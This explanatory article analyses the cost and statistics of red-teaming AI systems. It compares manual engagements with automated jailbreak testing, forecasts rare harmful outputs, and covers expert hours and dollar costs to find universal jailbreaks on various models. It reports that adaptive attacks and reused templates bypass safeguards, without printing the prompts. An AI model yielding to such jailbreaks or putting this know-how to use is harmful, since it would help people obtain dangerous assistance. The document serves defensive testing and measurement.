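A $21,600 saving is a poor reason to give up all four engagements, because they provide people who can notice a failure nobody had listed, and four reports from outsiders. The automated runs produce 52 dated records of how the system responded to attacks the software already contained or could generate. Adversa AI, which sells continuous testing, makes a similar distinction for auditors. It says a manual test shows that an outside expert has reviewed the system, while continuous testing shows that the company keeps checking it.

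Adversa AI expects most mature programs to combine engagements with automated testing. In the invented example, one engagement and 12 monthly automated runs, each with eight hours of triage, would cost $110,400, less than either option alone. However, people would test the product less often, and the company might take up to a month to detect a new weakness. For a product that changes twice a year, a single $40,000 engagement costs less than the automated set-up.

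### Does triage get easier?

The first few runs probably need the most checking. Suppose the first run raises 64 flags, which take 16 hours to check. In each later week, 48 flags repeat old ones and take a minute each, while 16 are new and take fifteen minutes each. Checking then takes 4.8 hours in a normal week and 261 hours over the year, instead of the 832 it would take at 16 hours a week. This reduces the total cost for the year from $200,800 to about $115,000.

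That saving depends on recognizing repeats without hiding real failures. The software has to compare replies as well as attacks, because the same attack can produce a harmless reply one week and a dangerous one the next. A new model can also change so many replies that the old decisions are no longer useful. If that happened four times in the year and each time required another 16-hour check, the total would rise to about $122,000, still well below the cost without reusing any decisions.

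Random variation also creates work. The recorded status of an attack that succeeds 30% of the time, tried once a week, would switch between "fixed" and "regressed" about 21 times a year even if nobody changed the system. Trying the attack several times a week would make the record steadier but increase the model bill.

The same problem affects alerts about the overall attack success rate. Suppose a company tracks 30 kinds of failure separately and sends an alert when a weekly rise is large enough that chance would produce it only 2.5% of the time. Even if the system never changed, the company would get about 38 false alerts a year. At two hours each, investigating them would take 76 hours and cost $11,400. After investigating a dozen false alerts, employees may well ignore the next one. The company can raise the threshold to get fewer false alerts, but it will then take longer to notice real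 changes.

### Is continuous testing cheaper and better?

Sellers of continuous testing have a good argument when systems change often. If a change creates a weakness at a random time, quarterly testing leaves it undetected for an average of six and a half weeks, compared with about half a week for weekly testing. If the weakness lets customers trick a chatbot into giving refunds worth $2,000 a week, weekly testing saves an average of $12,000. In the comparison with 16 hours of triage, automation costs $40,800 more than the engagements. Four such weaknesses a year would justify the extra cost, provided the software includes an attack that reveals them and someone reads the results promptly. A three-week triage backlog would cancel almost half of the benefit.

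Stored attacks become less useful as models improve. In late 2025, Gray Swan advertised automated testing against more than 1.8 million attack patterns, roughly the number of attempts in its public contest earlier that year. Only about 62,000 of those attempts succeeded, so if the patterns came from the contest, most had failed even against the models of the time. A large library can also make a system look safer every month because developers have fixed the failures its attacks reveal. New attacks reduce this problem and cost little in model calls to generate, but somebody has to check that they test something new, and results from before and after the set changes are not directly comparable.

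Finding failures faster doesn't help if nobody fixes them. Adversa AI concedes that without a process for triage and follow-up, results pile up and lead to no repairs. If each weekly run confirms five new failures and developers fix three a week, the company will have 104 open failures after a year. It would get more from spending part of the testing budget on repairs, or from testing every other week until developers catch up. The yearly comparison excludes repair costs for both options, although 52 runs may well create more repair work than four engagements.

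Cheaper tokens may not reduce the total either. Synack argues that when model use becomes cheaper, companies test more applications, test them more often and let agents explore for longer. If the charge for a run falls from $500 to $250 and the company in the example moves from 52 runs a year to 200, its run charges almost double, from $26,000 to $50,000. At eight hours of triage a run, triage costs rise from $62,400 to $240,000. To keep them at $62,400, the company would have to limit triage to about two hours a run, by improving the judge or leaving more flags unchecked.

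## How much testing is enough, and what does each further finding cost?

A company that tests every week still has to decide how many attacks to run each time. More attacks nearly always produce more successes, but many of them repeat a failure the company already knows about. New failures usually cost more to find as the test goes on.

### Why new findings get more expensive

Easy failures come first because a random attempt is most likely to hit them. If failure i appears in a share pᵢ of attempts, the expected number of different failures after n attempts is:

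D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

Suppose a system has 30 failures. Ten of them each appear once in 100 attempts, ten once in 1,000 and ten once in 10,000. The last two columns show the cost of finding one more failure, at one cent per prompt and at $1.84, the average cost of an agent rollout.

| Attempts so far | Successes | Different failures | Next new one at $0.01 | Next new one at $1.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
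| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.09 | $17 |
| 100 | 11 | 7 | $0.21 | $39 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 17 | $2.18 | $401 |
| 10,000 | 1,110 | 26 | $27 | $5,000 |

Successful attacks keep arriving at the same pace throughout testing, so a tester who counts only successes sees no diminishing returns. In the public prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. Some curves became steeper after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found an attack they could reuse. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

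Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and roughly 60 succeeded, breaking 13 of the 37 scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly 1,700 of 19,600 attempts succeeded, breaking all 37. In prize money, a success cost 17 times as much on Claude as on Gemini, but a broken scenario cost less than twice as much (about $136 versus $78), because most of the successes on Gemini broke a scenario that someone had already broken.

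Conventional software testing has a longer record. Fuzzing tests software by automatically feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time, and another study in which the number of bugs found rose in proportion to the code reached. If both patterns hold, the second day of a test finds as many new bugs as the third and fourth together, and the cost of a new bug doubles each time the test doubles in length.

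Testers may never run out of bugs to find. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) points out that new code keeps adding flaws to mature software, and cites a study of two web servers in which people discovered flaws at a roughly constant rate. New models and tools probably add flaws to AI products in the same way. A drop in new findings is therefore a reason to stop testing the current version, but not to skip testing the next one.

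Testers can estimate the cost of finding the next new failure from their own results. Using the Good–Turing estimate, they divide the number of failures seen exactly once by the total number of successful attacks to get the chance that the next successful attack will reveal a new failure. If 200 successful attacks reveal 30 different failures, ten of them seen only once, that chance is about 10/200, or 5%. If each successful attack costs $40 to find and check, the next new failure will cost about $800, as long as the testers keep attacking in the same way.

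### The rule of three

Finding nothing also gives some information. If each random trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

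| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed | At $0.01 a prompt | At $1.84 a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $5,520 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $552,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $3 million | $552 million |

A very popular product may need the amount of testing in the last row. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred.

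The prices in the table exclude triage. The bound also depends on the judge model catching every failure. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated judges with human labels on 600 replies and found that the judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,900 trials instead of 3,000. If one failure turns up, it takes about 4,700 trials even with a perfect judge.

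The bound applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an attack success rate is an estimate only relative to a stated probabilistic threat model, which describes who might attack and how likely they are to try each attack. A random sample of 3,000 conversations with last month's customers supports a bound for similar customers, but not for criminals or users who write in a new language.

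The rule fails against an adversary who adapts, because they don't choose inputs at random. Someone who reads each refusal and changes the next attempt may find an input that random sampling would hit once in a billion tries. Nasr and colleagues used this approach to beat defenses that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. Newer models have the same weakness. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed disguises almost never worked any more, while adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

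### Forecasting rare failures

Even without an adversary, 300,000 agent rollouts are more than most testers can afford. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate rare failures from a much smaller test. A prompt that the model refuses once may still work on the thousandth try. The method therefore uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior, which can be measured even if every reply in an ordinary test would be harmless.

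The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
3. Extend the line to rarer prompts to forecast the worst one in a much larger set.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will work about once in 180 tries and the worst of 100,000 about once in 50.

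Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a large error for a budget, but the forecast can still show whether a model is likely to fail in its first week.

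The forecasts can also help a red team choose an attacker model. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts led to the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they led to the right one 79% of the time.

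Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. Estimating the chance of any harmful reply requires repeated sampling. At a cent a reply, sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts costs $1,000. Sampling as many for each of 100,000 prompts would cost $100,000, so a forecast from the 1,000 prompts costs a hundredth as much.

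*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful replies with fewer samples. In the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times. Those 3.13 million replies would cost $31,300 at a cent each. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. However, the tester needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders testing a closed model rarely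 have.

A method that needs no such access forecasts what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the share of harmful requests that an attack will break within N tries from the share it breaks within n:

Share at N ≈ 1 − (1 − share at n) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from how much the requests differ in difficulty. If 100 tries per request break 60% of requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 tries should break about 84%. Forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. For 200 requests at $1.84 a try, stopping at 100 tries per request instead of 1,000 would save $331,200. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by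 the fifteenth, so a test with only one try per request can rank attacks wrongly.

All these forecasts assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and they checked forecasts only for deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Schwarzer and Niekum later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Better statistics may not help if the test contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt, because the model's replies to common prompts may be poor evidence of how it handles the rare ones.

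Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line used to forecast them. In two artificial settings, this made the squared forecast error 14 to 60 times smaller without making the models riskier. The method would move some of the cost of testing to the developer, since it requires the ability to train the model.

### How many expert hours does a bypass take?

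The best public measure of how hard it is for people to invent an attack is the time an expert needs. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers searched each for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. At $150 an hour, the cost of the testers' time rose from $25 to more than $1,050.

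Part of the increase in time arose because the testers broke the first system with a publicly known jailbreak but had to develop a new one for the second. The increase still matters to a buyer, because a tester with a four-hour budget would have broken the first system and reported the second as clean.

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two systems | Biological | 10 minutes |
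| Later of the two systems | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cyber | "Hours" for some jailbreaks |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which adds that the institute couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix. According to a summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card by Penligent, a security vendor, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch and expected further testing to find similar ones after OpenAI had dealt with those it reported.

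These times don't show a steady trend, because difficulty depends heavily on what is requested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI also found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its robustness, and attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. A developer that invests in defenses should therefore expect to pay more for each finding, and should budget more hours for the next test even if the last one found little.

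### Is the attacker's cost a good measure of security?

In a study from the nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues express robustness in dollars. In July 2026 they tested leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biological or cyber threats.

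| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Timm and colleagues kept costs down by testing in stages. Running all 1,500 combinations on 360 requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, or $21,600 at a cent each. The first stage used only 40 requests, so it took 240,000 attempts, or $2,400. A combination advanced only in fields where it had worked on at least half the requests. Staging saves the most on well-defended models, where few combinations advance.

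The expert's success rate on Grok 4.5 was 77%, compared with 6% for random search, which shows how much the price of each finding depends on the attacker's skill. But the expert's choices worked best in the same fields as the random ones, and Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise sharpened attacks on known weak points instead of uncovering different ones. The 385 jailbreaks therefore represent far fewer than 385 separate weaknesses.

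The price of finding a jailbreak is easier to compare across models than a list of failures, and it rises as defenses improve. The main objection is that only the first attacker has to pay it. If someone spends $14,000 to find a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the cost is $14 each. The bypass in UK AISI's test took only 10 minutes because somebody else had already found it.

How quickly the developer repairs the failure affects how much this objection matters. A $14,000 jailbreak costs attackers $7,000 per day of use if it works for two days, but only $140 per day if it works for 100. The price of finding a jailbreak is therefore more informative alongside the developer's usual repair time. For open-weight models, repair time is effectively unlimited, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

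Attackers can also switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model people can access. Doubling the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 would do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58. Anthropic may still have good reason to pay for the improvement, because it would protect its customers and reputation.

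FAR.AI's prices are more reliable as a ranking than as estimates of what a criminal would pay. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and the tests excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as fundamentally secure if a cluster of rented processors can break it in a day. A $14,000 cost might deter a casual user but is unlikely to stop a well-funded group.

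### When should testers stop?

Testers commonly stop when the budget runs out, when they have gone a set number of hours without a finding, or when they have run enough trials to support a target bound on risk. The table shows what testers can conclude under each rule if they find nothing.

| Stopping rule | Example | Cost | Claim a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 25 tester-days on a chatbot | £40,000 | This much effort by these testers found nothing |
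| Hours without a finding | 21 expert hours | $3,150 | Similar testers would need more than seven hours on average |
| Target bound on risk | 3,000 random agent rollouts | $5,520 | Similar inputs cause failures less than once in 1,000 times |

A fixed budget makes costs predictable and allows a fair comparison between two versions tested the same way. But it gives no estimate of the failures not yet found, and if testers were still finding new ones on the last day, they probably stopped too early. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for capability tests by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. A red team could do something similar by extending the test until new findings slow down, though it would have to keep some money in reserve.

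The claim about hours comes from the rule of three. If bypasses occur at a constant average rate and testers find none in T hours, they can say with 95% confidence that the average time to find one is more than T/3 hours. They therefore need 21 hours without a bypass to support a claim of seven hours, but only half an hour to support a claim of ten minutes. If a model takes 40 times as long to break, a clean result costs about 40 times as much.

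This calculation assumes that the testers planned a single 21-hour test. If they start a new 21-hour count after every finding, they have many chances to reach 21 hours by luck. Suppose the true average is seven hours per bypass and the testers have found ten. The chance that at least one of the ten waits lasted 21 hours or more is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single wait. A report should therefore give the total hours and all the findings, not just the hours since the last finding. The rate may also fall because the testers have run out of ideas, and a new team could then start finding bypasses immediately.

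A target bound supports the most precise claim, but only for random inputs to an unchanged system. If a failure appears after 2,000 trials and the developer fixes it, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system. Restarts can make the final cost hard to predict. For an agent at $1.84 a rollout, each restart after 2,000 trials adds $3,680 to the bill.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources. This applies to every stopping rule, so a buyer should ask what access the testers had, as well as why they stopped.

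For ordinary failures, a developer can compare the cost of finding the next failure with the loss it would prevent. If a typical undiscovered failure would cost the company $2,000, it is worth paying $401 to find the next one, but not $5,000. This comparison is not useful when the failure is a model helping with biological weapons, because the possible loss is so large that it would justify almost any testing budget. The developer then has to compare another hour of testing with other uses of the same money, such as faster repairs or better monitoring of real use, which can also limit the harm from a jailbreak that the testers never found.
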